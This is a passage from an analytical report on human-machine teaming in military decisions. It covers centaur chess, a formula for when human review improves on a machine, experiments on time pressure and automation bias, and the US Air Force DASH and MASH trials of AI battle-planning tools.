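Such results show that, even with nearly three years for a tournament, skilled people could no longer turn whatever they added into wins over each other. People may still contribute something that doesn't affect the score. If the best play on both sides leads to a draw, a player who improves on the engine and one who copies it will both score half a point.

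At ordinary speeds, computers alone now play the best chess, according to War on the Rocks. Tournaments at the time supported Scharre's 2015 claim that hybrid teams were the best at chess, but the claim was already in doubt for 90-minute games.

### The cyborg period

Some writers on AI generalise from this history. In their account, people do a task best at first, then teams beat both people and machines during a "cyborg period", and finally machines alone do at least as well as teams. Different tasks would pass through these stages at different times. Some might never leave the cyborg period, and others might skip it.

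The accuracy formula shows what would end such a period. If d and f stay the same while the machine improves, the team leads until the machine's accuracy reaches:

a = d ÷ (d + f)

Suppose a person who scores 60% alone corrects half of a machine's errors but changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones. The team outperforms the person once the machine's accuracy passes 25%, and the machine outperforms the team once its accuracy passes 83%. If the machine's accuracy rose by five percentage points a year, the cyborg period, when the team beats both the person and the machine, would last about 12 years.

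If the person spoiled only one right answer in 20, the cyborg period would last until the machine was right 91% of the time. If the machine's remaining errors became subtler as it improved, and a person who spoiled a tenth of its right answers repaired only a fifth of its errors, the period would end at 67%. Haste can change both the share of right answers spoiled (d) and the share of errors repaired (f), so the same machine may be past its cyborg period for decisions made in a minute and still in it for decisions made in a day. Cowen described that pattern in 2013.

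A team can be sure of doing at least as well as its machine only if the person always accepts the machine's answer or knows exactly when to intervene. Always accepting the answer adds no accuracy, and the experiments suggest that people rarely know exactly when to intervene. Even a small gain from human review may not be worthwhile if spending the same time on more computing would have produced a bigger one.

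*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against treating centaur chess as simply a success or a failure. It argues that as machines improve, people who can no longer contribute at one level may still contribute at another. Cramton and Stephen, for example, contributed openings and knowledge of their engines as well as moves. A commander who can no longer improve a machine's routes might still improve the goals and limits it works from. Centaur teams could also give way to the minotaur teams that Sparrow and Henschke describe.

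### War has no final score

Chess may be a poor guide to how human-machine teams perform in war. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone agrees who won. A commander has none of these advantages, and people who expect centaur teams to last in war often base their argument on these differences.

Hidden information is probably the weakest part of their case. Poker players can't see each other's cards, yet the program Libratus beat professionals. War on the Rocks quotes one of them, Daniel McAulay, who said it split its bets into as many as five sizes, which he thought no person could do. Hidden information helps the person only when they have information that the machine lacks, like the telephone call about the radar.

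The argument for teaming a person with a machine is stronger when the rules can change. Suppose a machine is right 97% of the time until the enemy starts using a new kind of jammer, and 70% of the time afterwards. A person who corrects 30% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers would lower accuracy to 93% before the change but raise it to about 75% afterwards. This is a numerical version of Scharre's point that machines are brittle and people adapt. The Modern War Institute similarly holds that people remain indispensable for unknown problems with unknown solutions.

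The calculation assumes that the person corrects errors just as well in the new conditions. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested teams on three tasks, using examples unlike those the machine had learned from. The teams did not beat the machine alone. People are supposed to help most with such unfamiliar examples, though the study did not involve soldiers or an enemy. An officer may also not know that the machine's accuracy has fallen, and if she trusts it as much as before, she will correct fewer errors than she could.

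Military decisions are also hard to judge because they have no agreed score. An engine can play millions of games and learn from the result of each, but a headquarters fights few battles, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Some disagreements also have no right answer. Two commanders who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether to accept more risk to the fighters to keep the blast further from the clinic. A person who makes that choice is doing the moral agent's job, so it makes no sense to count the choice as a repaired or spoiled answer.

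This protects a role for people, but it also makes it hard to show that a team chooses better than its machine. If two experienced colonels disagree about which plan is sound, a, d and f have no agreed values for that problem. Researchers can measure them only on problems whose answers experts can check, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel for its route, and a machine often needs the least help with those.

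## What time pressure does to human checking

The time available can affect how often a person corrects a machine's wrong answers and how often they wrongly overrule its right ones. An officer with five minutes can form her own view of a strike plan before comparing it with the machine's, but with ten seconds she can do little more than look for something odd.

### How haste weakens a check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Haste can cause it in more than one way, most simply by leading the person to skip independent judgement. In the launcher example, a hurried major would read the recommended option first and never work out what she would have done without it.

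Even if she does think it over, she may anchor on the recommendation, meaning she starts from it and moves too little. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier psychology on how time pressure affects this. Moving away from an anchor takes mental effort, and people short of time may stop sooner. Pressure also narrows attention, so people use less of the information in front of them. The major might check the blast circle around the clinic but not what the plan assumes about radars.

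Haste can also make an officer reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is good, a tendency called algorithm aversion. If she has no time to find out why the machine recommends approaching from the north, she may drop that plan and use the route she knows. Outright rejection leads her to replace more of the machine's right answers with wrong ones, whereas skipped judgement, anchoring and narrow attention mean she corrects fewer of its errors.

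### Ten seconds or twenty-five

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how time limits affect people's anchoring on an AI's predictions. They asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class, given ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases with feedback, each person judged 36 more while seeing the AI's prediction. These cases came in blocks of nine, with a limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case depending on the block. The researchers told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases of medium difficulty that a trained person had a fair chance of getting right.

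People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other 28 cases they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore seemed to help them catch errors without making them disagree more often in the other cases. The estimated gain was about one percentage point per extra second, but with so few people it could have been from 0.1 to 1.8.

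A difference of that size can determine whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a machine is right 85% of the time, and an officer repairs its errors at these rates but also changes a tenth of its right answers. The team would be right about 84% of the time with 10 seconds per case, slightly worse than the machine alone, and about 87% of the time with 25 seconds.

A larger experiment by the same researchers suggests that time matters less. Its 479 participants did the same task but were given three useful facts that the AI lacked. One group never saw the AI's predictions. In cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, that group answered correctly 62% of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds but saw the wrong prediction were correct 38% of the time. A group with 17.5 seconds for every case did about as well, at 36%. So the AI's wrong answer misled people even when they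 had enough time to do the task unaided, and the extra seconds alone made almost no difference.

### Whichever answer comes first

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether the order of events matters. Their participants, also recruited online, prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by applying a page of logical rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The AI alone scored 70%, with half marks for second-best answers.

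In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without. The timers recommended 60 seconds a puzzle but did not enforce it. Some people got no advice, some saw it along with the puzzle, and some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. (A further group got a random mix.)

| | No AI | Advice shown first | Own answer first |
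|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score, timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle, no timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Accepted flawed advice, no timer | – | 41% | 36% |
| Accepted flawed advice, timer | – | 59% | 44% |

With the advice shown first, people under the timer accepted flawed recommendations much more often. They also gained more from the advice, which added 23 points for them and 11 for people who could take their time, because hurried people did so badly without it. Anyone arguing for removing the machine from rushed decisions has to account for that 23-point gain as well as the 59%.

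An earlier experiment with 159 people turned the timers on and off every five minutes. Acceptance of flawed advice rose from 51% to 56% under time pressure, a difference that could have been due to chance. One likely reason the difference was so small is that people kept up their pace after the timer disappeared. If the same happens in a headquarters, an officer who has spent a week approving targets in seconds may rush a decision for which she has an hour.

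Time pressure had a different effect on people who had already given their own answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. They usually followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision. Having less time before the first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI, and the result depended on the task.

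These results suggest that time pressure favours whichever answer comes first, whether it is the machine's or the person's. But in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, the answer-first group became slightly more willing to accept flawed advice under the timer, while Cao and colleagues' result would predict the opposite. Swaroop and colleagues put both stages under time pressure, so their experiment can't show which stage was responsible.

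*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a test closer to professional work, in which 28 participants revised pathology estimates after seeing an AI's figure. Their reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a small rise that combines reliance on good and bad advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to draw on the same experiment, reports that average confidence barely changed under time pressure, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. An officer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether her checking has weakened.

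### Some people resist better than others

Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two halves by how often they accepted flawed advice. The half that accepted it less often scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without AI, even under the timer. The other half did not reliably beat the AI. Part of that gap comes from the sorting itself, since accepting bad advice lowers a score. But when the researchers sorted people by how often they accepted flawed advice in the first ten minutes and scored them on the second ten, the more resistant half still beat the AI.

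Personality questionnaires predicted almost none of this. Headquarters staff who want to know who checks well under pressure would probably learn more by planting errors in an exercise and recording who finds them.

### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study with a military theme, is a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few visible features, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The survey described the teammate as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The teammate's advice was right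 or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn expected a little knowledge of AI to be more dangerous than none or a lot. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index of background. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret the lower chance at the start as aversion to AI, the peak as automation bias among people who knew just enough to be overconfident, and the fall as better judgement.

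The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks because it counts every change of answer, good or bad, so someone who ignores all advice also scores low. Changing an answer was often reasonable because people averaged 53% when practicing with no time limit, on a task where guessing scores 50%. The high end of the curve may also be based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

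A further analysis gives the theory better support. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of answer changes that fixed a mistake instead of creating one rose from about half for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with a lot.

People changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice. Those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so time pressure may not have been the cause. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not commanders in action, and mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy put no one's life at risk.

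### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer.

When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. The real gap may be wider, because the cadets probably started out right more often (they scored 77% in practice, compared with the public's 52%) and so had more right answers to be talked out of. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the public did so at nearly the same rate for both.

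Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups, at about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the figure includes many rounds in which they already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

The cadets had more AI education than the public, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped them, but their experiment didn't vary training. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy, and they took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots were common. The gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and AI background, which makes skill at the task a less likely explanation but doesn't show that training caused the gap.

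### What the remedies cost in seconds

Making people answer before they see the advice is the best tested of the usual remedies. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, it cut acceptance of flawed advice from 59% to 44% but added 14 seconds per puzzle, about a third more time. The overall scores, 76% and 74%, were too close to show a clear difference. The result was more promising on hard puzzles, where the people most inclined to accept flawed advice scored 70% when they answered first, compared with 55% otherwise, though this comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

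An extra 14 seconds per request matters more when requests queue. Suppose an officer receives one request a minute on average and needs 41 seconds for each. Under the queueing model used earlier for drones, she is busy 68% of the time, and the average request takes about two minutes from arrival to answer. If she needs 55 seconds for each, she is busy 92% of the time, and the average request takes 11 minutes. For a single strike decision with 20 minutes available, the same 14 seconds would hardly matter.

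The extra time needed to answer before seeing the AI's advice also varies with the task. Swaroop and colleagues cite a clinical-imaging experiment, *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which answering first took no longer than seeing the AI's findings from the start. They also note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to advice that could correct it.

Explanations look like a poor use of time when time is short. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's prediction alone with three kinds of written explanation. The explanations changed how often people relied on the AI but not how accurate they were. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone. The most persuasive explanations also slowed their answers, even though timing began only after the whole text had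 appeared. At ordinary reading speed, 100 words take about 25 seconds, which is more time than answering first added for Swaroop and colleagues' participants.

A short statement that the officer can check may work better than an argument, though none of these experiments compared the two. The major can read "Assumes the northern radar is off" in two or three seconds and know which telephone call to make.

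A confidence label takes almost no time to read. In Rastogi and colleagues' larger experiment, one group saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low, and got 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 for the rest. When the AI's confidence was low and its prediction was wrong, this group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 36–38% in the other groups that saw its predictions. The average time per case was the same in all those groups. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the label does not protect against errors made with high confidence, which a machine could well make when it faces a new kind of jammer or decoy.

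The same experiment suggests that people need to know why they are being hurried. A group given the same split of time but no label agreed with the AI less often when it was confident. Rastogi and colleagues think these people noticed that they got extra time mainly for dubious predictions and came to distrust the AI in general.

Training takes hours beforehand but adds no time to the decision itself, so it may be the only practical remedy for the fastest decisions. The cadets' results are encouraging, but a proper test would train a randomly chosen half of a group and then give everyone the same wrong advice under the same time limit.

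### From the laboratory to the command post

Officers in a command post should also anchor on a machine's answer. People did so in tasks involving student records, logic puzzles and pathology, and there is no obvious reason military personnel would be immune. Officers probably also vary in how strongly they anchor, though the share who resist bad advice could be quite different from the share of online volunteers who do.

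The percentages should not be applied to military commanders. The participants worked alone, for a few seconds or a minute at a time, on problems whose evidence all fitted on one screen. A commander has a staff, years of experience and responsibility for the result, all of which could improve checking. But she may also be frightened or short of sleep, and the evidence she needs may be in another room. None of the experiments shows the net effect of these differences.

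These experiments may also overstate how well people check machines, because their machines were wrong so often. Rastogi and colleagues' first group saw a wrong prediction in 15 of 36 cases, enough to keep anyone alert. A system good enough for a headquarters might be wrong once in a hundred cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 99 good recommendations in a row is badly prepared to catch an error in the hundredth, and time pressure is unlikely to make her check more carefully.

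For decisions with a deadline in minutes, a headquarters could get some of the benefit of forming an answer before seeing the machine's, without slowing the commander. One staff officer could work only from the raw reports and note down a preferred option and its main risk while the major reviews the machine's plan. If the two disagree, the major can spend her remaining time on the points where they differ. The method takes one officer's attention instead of the team's time, and it fails when the deadline is shorter than the few minutes that officer needs.

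## Trials with military planners

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing AI planning tools with serving battle managers, in trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. These trials are closer to a real command post than experiments with online volunteers are. In the third trial, the tools drafted plans in under a minute while people took about 19 minutes, and the best tool's plans were sound twice as often as people's. But most of the published figures compare software with people, so they don't show whether an officer using the software does better than the software alone.

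### How a DASH trial works

The Air Force team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect Air and Space Force units, leads the trials. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts them in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies to take part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions. Each of the first three trials covered a small part of that process.

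Battle managers first work through a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force watch and ask questions, some as basic as what each crew member does. They then write software for one part of the job, try it in more simulated battles and change it in response to the crews' comments. At the end of the two-week event, the crews use the software in a simulated battle similar to the first.

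This is a good way to build software quickly, but it makes the measurements harder to interpret. Every crew does its unaided run first, so it has had days of practice on similar battles by the time it uses the tools. The Air Force can't reverse the order because the tools don't exist at the start. A second unaided run at the end would show how much the crews had improved through practice alone.

The squadron's separate "capstone" experiments test tools that are closer to entering service, and they have a similar problem. DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) describes one in which American and allied crews used the same scenario throughout. Repeating a scenario keeps the difficulty constant but lets the crews learn it.

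Assessors compare the DASH runs on speed, the number of answers and how many of them are good. The published accounts call a good answer "valid", or "viable and tactically valid", without defining either term. They also don't mention whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Experienced officers can disagree about a plan, so a judge who expected the software to do well could have favoured it without meaning to.

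### Seven times faster

In April 2025, DASH-1 brought together American and Canadian battle managers, four company teams and one Air Force team. The software had to work out which battlefield actions, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one, were possible, permissible and desirable.

The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that battle managers made decisions seven times faster on average with the tools than without them. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its error rate was about the same as theirs.

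Only the sevenfold figure describes people and software working together. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems people could address. But in Henley's account, Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team, credited the software with responding to those problems, which it can do without anyone reading the responses. The error rate is also the software's, so it is unclear whether the faster teams made more or fewer mistakes than before.

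The sevenfold speedup limits how much checking the teams can have done, because review can't have taken more than a seventh of the old decision time. If a decision used to take 10 minutes (an invented figure, since the Air Force has not published the real one), a team would have at most 86 seconds to read the software's answer, judge it and give the order. That may be enough if the tool presents the answer clearly, but it is also short enough for haste to affect the team's judgment.

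### Eight seconds, and some plans that would fail

In July 2025, six companies and one military team wrote software for DASH-2 to find the best available weapon for a given target. The best option is often a combination. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, gave DefenseScoop the example of two weapons on two aircraft, supported by an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The choices included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyberattacks, which Air Force crews seldom use.

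Software could help with this task by suggesting options a person would overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that if he needed to investigate something, he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment, which suggests he might also have trouble judging a plan that relied on it.

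Officials gave figures for the software's speed that are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is 120 times faster for the whole set, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, put the speed gain at 16 times. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about 10 minutes.

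The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) adds that recommendations took less than ten seconds. If that was 16 times faster than people, people needed under three minutes, not 10 or 16. Ohlund may have averaged over different problems or counted some of the time people spent with the tools, but the published accounts don't explain his figure. Whichever number is right, the software drafts much faster than people do.

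The Department of War called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", while Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both can be true, because people's plans weren't all viable either. The harder problem is that, according to Claude, the software made subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Breaking Defense points out that these take more expertise to catch than blatant ones.

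Some errors in the early trials had simple causes. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney told DefenseScoop that the Air Force had not given the software any weather data, which a person would consider without being told to. A single correction to one company's program would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. Officials presented this as encouraging, and it is for a program written in two weeks, but it also means that one fault made about a fifth of the tool's recommendations invalid. A headquarters that relied on the tool before anyone found the fault would have repeatedly received the same kind of bad advice.

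### Three minutes for 300 solutions

During one hour of DASH-2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. The accounts don't give the length of a solution, so the table gives reading times for three assumed lengths, at the ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute.

| Length of each solution | Number one officer could read in an hour | Time to read all 6,000 |
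|---|---|---|
| 15 words (one line) | About 950 | 6.3 hours |
| 100 words | About 140 | 42 hours |
| 400 words | About 36 | A week, day and night |

An officer with 20 problems to solve in an hour has three minutes for each. If each solution is 100 words long and she does nothing but read, she can get through seven of the 300, with no time left to compare them. Even if every solution fitted on one line, she could read less than a sixth of them.

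The tools therefore ranked their solutions according to the commander's intent and the changing situation, and often gave reasons for the ranking. This makes the output usable, but it also means the software makes most of the choice before the officer sees anything. It matters far more how often the top few solutions are sound than how many are ranked below them. A list of 300 solutions also doesn't provide 300 independent chances of being right, since they all share the program's gaps and would, for example, all ignore the weather if the program had no weather data.

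Ohlund has a better argument for producing so many plans. In an account of the third trial published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, he explained that a bomber might approach its target by several routes, each needing different refuelling, intelligence and protection. If software has worked out all of them, the commander still has alternatives when the situation changes. Nobody needs to read 300 plans for this to be useful, provided the software can find the ones that still work after a change such as a tanker turning back.

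### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

DASH-3 took place in September 2025, with seven software teams and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had to produce whole courses of action. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others involved investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted.

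According to DVIDS, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97%. The plans took account of risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, which are answers that an AI system makes up.

He then listed many caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most operators knew air operations but had to plan for sea, space and electronic warfare as well. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked on unclassified imitations of their usual networks, with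 made-up performance data instead of the figures they knew.

People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages that ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. At 400 words a page, reading it once would take over half an hour. Many people forgot or misremembered the details under pressure, as expected given the limits of short-term memory, but Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

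The developers of the best tool had also prepared its data. They put everything into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something the program could use. The 97% result therefore reflects their preparation as well as the tool itself. The operators had no equivalent, such as a one-page table of the weapons that mattered. Giving them one would be a simple way to test how much of the gap came from how the data was presented.

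Comparing the best tool with people in general also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose that seven tools are equally good, each right 85% of the time, and that judges score 20 plans from each. On average, the highest score will be about 95% by luck. Luck would matter much less with hundreds of plans per tool, but neither DVIDS nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the judges scored or how the other six tools did. Chance is unlikely to explain most of a gap of 49 percentage points, but it could easily explain why the best tool looked nearly perfect.

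A viable plan may still need work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. The tools' under-a-minute figure does not include the time she needed to improve the plans.

Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's scheme requires for an executable plan. If software did all 13, each step were right 97% of the time and nobody corrected anything, the plan would be right about 67% of the time. This assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that any one of them ruins the plan. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners by itself.

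None of this changes the main finding that, on unfamiliar problems with a lot of new data and little time, a well-prepared program produced many more sound plans than trained people did. Real wars also bring unfamiliar problems, but those are less likely to come with a clean, complete briefing pack. In DASH-3, people still had to simulate the weather by announcing airfield closures and delays themselves.

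### Joining the tools together

The Air Force combined the three tasks in a two-week trial called MASH in May 2026. One tool listed possible actions against a target, a second ranked the forces that could carry them out, and a third added the support each option would need. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory connected them. Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, a report in a Turkish business newspaper, puts the number of participants at about 100, which the American accounts do not confirm.

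Linking the tools is an engineering achievement, and it tests a part of planning that the earlier trials left out. It also means that errors in one tool can affect the next. If the first tool fails to list an action, the second cannot match it and the third does not plan for it.

Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that all the tools shared one display, so operators had the same experience whichever company's program was running. This reduces training, but it could make it harder for operators to learn each program's weaknesses, the way the 2005 freestyle chess winners learned those of their engines.

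The only speed figure comes from one participant. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could do five or six in the same time, or roughly one every 10 minutes. Over that week, the team had also practiced and the developers had worked on improving the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends resembled the previous results.

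Sochia's estimate is informative because it appears to include the time people spent. His team took about 10 minutes to turn plans generated in seconds into a finished tasking. His five- to sixfold gain is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH-1 and far below the 16- to 400-fold gains that officials reported for software in DASH-2. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but we would expect this pattern if human work limits the speed-up.

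The Air Force announced the results of another DASH trial on 8 September 2026. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed partway through the scenario. Software measured runs with and without the companies' tools as they happened, so developers and operators could see at once how the tools changed the results. Henley's article, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed, accuracy or workload. Ohlund said that future trials would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic, but they would make "97% valid" much harder to define.

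### The missing team score

| Trial | Speed | Quality | What the figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | 7 times faster | Errors on par with people | Speed: people with tools. Errors: software |
| DASH-2 | 16 to 400 times faster | "On par", though some plans were not viable | Software |
| DASH-3 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97% valid, against 48% | Software, with the best tool's quality |
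| MASH | 5 or 6 taskings in the time of one | No figure | One team with tools, by its captain's estimate |
| DASH, September 2026 | No figure | No figure | – |

No trial has a published score for the quality of the plans that people approved or changed after seeing the software's suggestions. The Air Force may well have the data, since the Department of War wrote that the final demonstrations in DASH-2 compared people working alone with people using the software, on quality as well as speed. But the only quality results it published were for the accuracy of the software.

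DASH-3 reported scores of 48% for people and 97% for the best tool, but none for the two working together. A team could score anywhere between those figures or slightly above them. It would beat the tool only if reviewers were more than 32 times as likely to fix a bad plan as to spoil a good one. People who scored 48% writing plans might do better reviewing them, since finding a fault can be easier than writing a good plan, but it would be surprising if they reached that ratio on problems they had never trained for. Reviewers are more likely to improve on a weaker tool, such as the one in DASH-2 whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time.

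The accounts also omit how long anyone spent on review. If checking takes five minutes, a tool that cuts a 19-minute task to one minute would make the team about three times faster, not 19 times. Officials who quote only the tool's time overstate how much faster the team works, unless nobody checks the plan.

The published accounts of these trials also give no workload figures, whereas Miller published average workload ratings for the 1998 helicopter trial. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing did collect workload data in DASH-2, and its analysis contributed to the September 2026 trial, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources".

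A tool that makes each decision easier could still leave a battle manager busier. If Sochia's team completes six taskings in an hour instead of one, it makes six times as many final choices. Each may take less effort, but the hour could be more tiring, especially if most of the work is now checking. A single rating taken after a short simulation would not show whether people could sustain that pace for a whole shift.

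The Air Force could fill the largest gap without a new kind of trial. Its measuring software would need to save the plan each tool first proposed and the plan the officer finally sent. Judges who didn't know which was which could then score both. The difference in scores would show whether the officers had improved the plans, and the time between the two versions would show how long they took.

### The machine said it was okay

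The US Army has tried a general-purpose language model that staff officers question in ordinary words. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two games at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In the first game, students on a course for army strategists worked on a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the one Donovan first suggested. But neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the facilitator considered an obvious concern. Nothing in the scenario or the students' papers mentioned it.

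A single omission is weak support for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. Taiwan's importance to relations between the United States and China is hardly unprecedented, and the students missed it too. The game is better evidence that a person and a machine can overlook the same thing, particularly when the machine works from what the person has given it. Asking Donovan which countries the policy had overlooked would have been a simple further test. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do better or worse.

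The second game concerned US Army forces in the Pacific. Organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan because of problems in an earlier experiment. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it, still early in the game. Donovan's plan looked reasonable but did not account for limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

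This is the closest these trials come to documenting anchoring by a military staff. It also suggests that delaying access to a tool is not enough to prevent anchoring unless people settle on their own answer first. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before consulting the software. They also want staff training to include examples of models failing, and they want staffs to stop using models whenever officers begin to lose their grasp of the plan.

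Two games are too few to show how often any of this happens. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and they don't report how a comparable team did without Donovan. Observers who had already seen problems with the tool may have noticed its failures more than its help.

Wilcox and William Barry had earlier made a wider argument in *Neocentaur*, an essay that the Modern War Institute published in May 2025. They want to pair people with different software at different levels of command. For strategy, a person would work with a system that combines a language model with rule-based software. At corps and division headquarters, software that reliably gives the same answer to the same question would calculate things like the fuel and time a brigade needs to reach its objective. They expect this to take seconds instead of the several hours a talented planner needs. They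 would keep purely generative planning tools away from some staff sections because they fear losing original ideas.

Barry and Wilcox also describe "minotaur drift", in which tired or hurried staff gradually let an assistive tool direct their thinking. A division operations officer told them that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create". Nguyen used the DASH-3 tools in much this way. Editing saves time, but the editor starts from the machine's plan. According to the essay, Barry and Wilcox tested their model in classrooms and wargames, but the essay doesn't describe a design or give results. The model is a proposal, and because Wilcox co-wrote both works, they are not two independent findings.

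Another Army college had a better experience. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports on a wargame at the Command and General Staff College in November 2025, in which AI helped novice planners complete more work and apply doctrine more deeply. That is plausible, since novices have the most doctrine still to learn. The article also reports that the DASH trials cut the time needed to judge wargame outcomes from hours to minutes, but the Air Force's own accounts describe a different benefit, faster decisions by battle managers.

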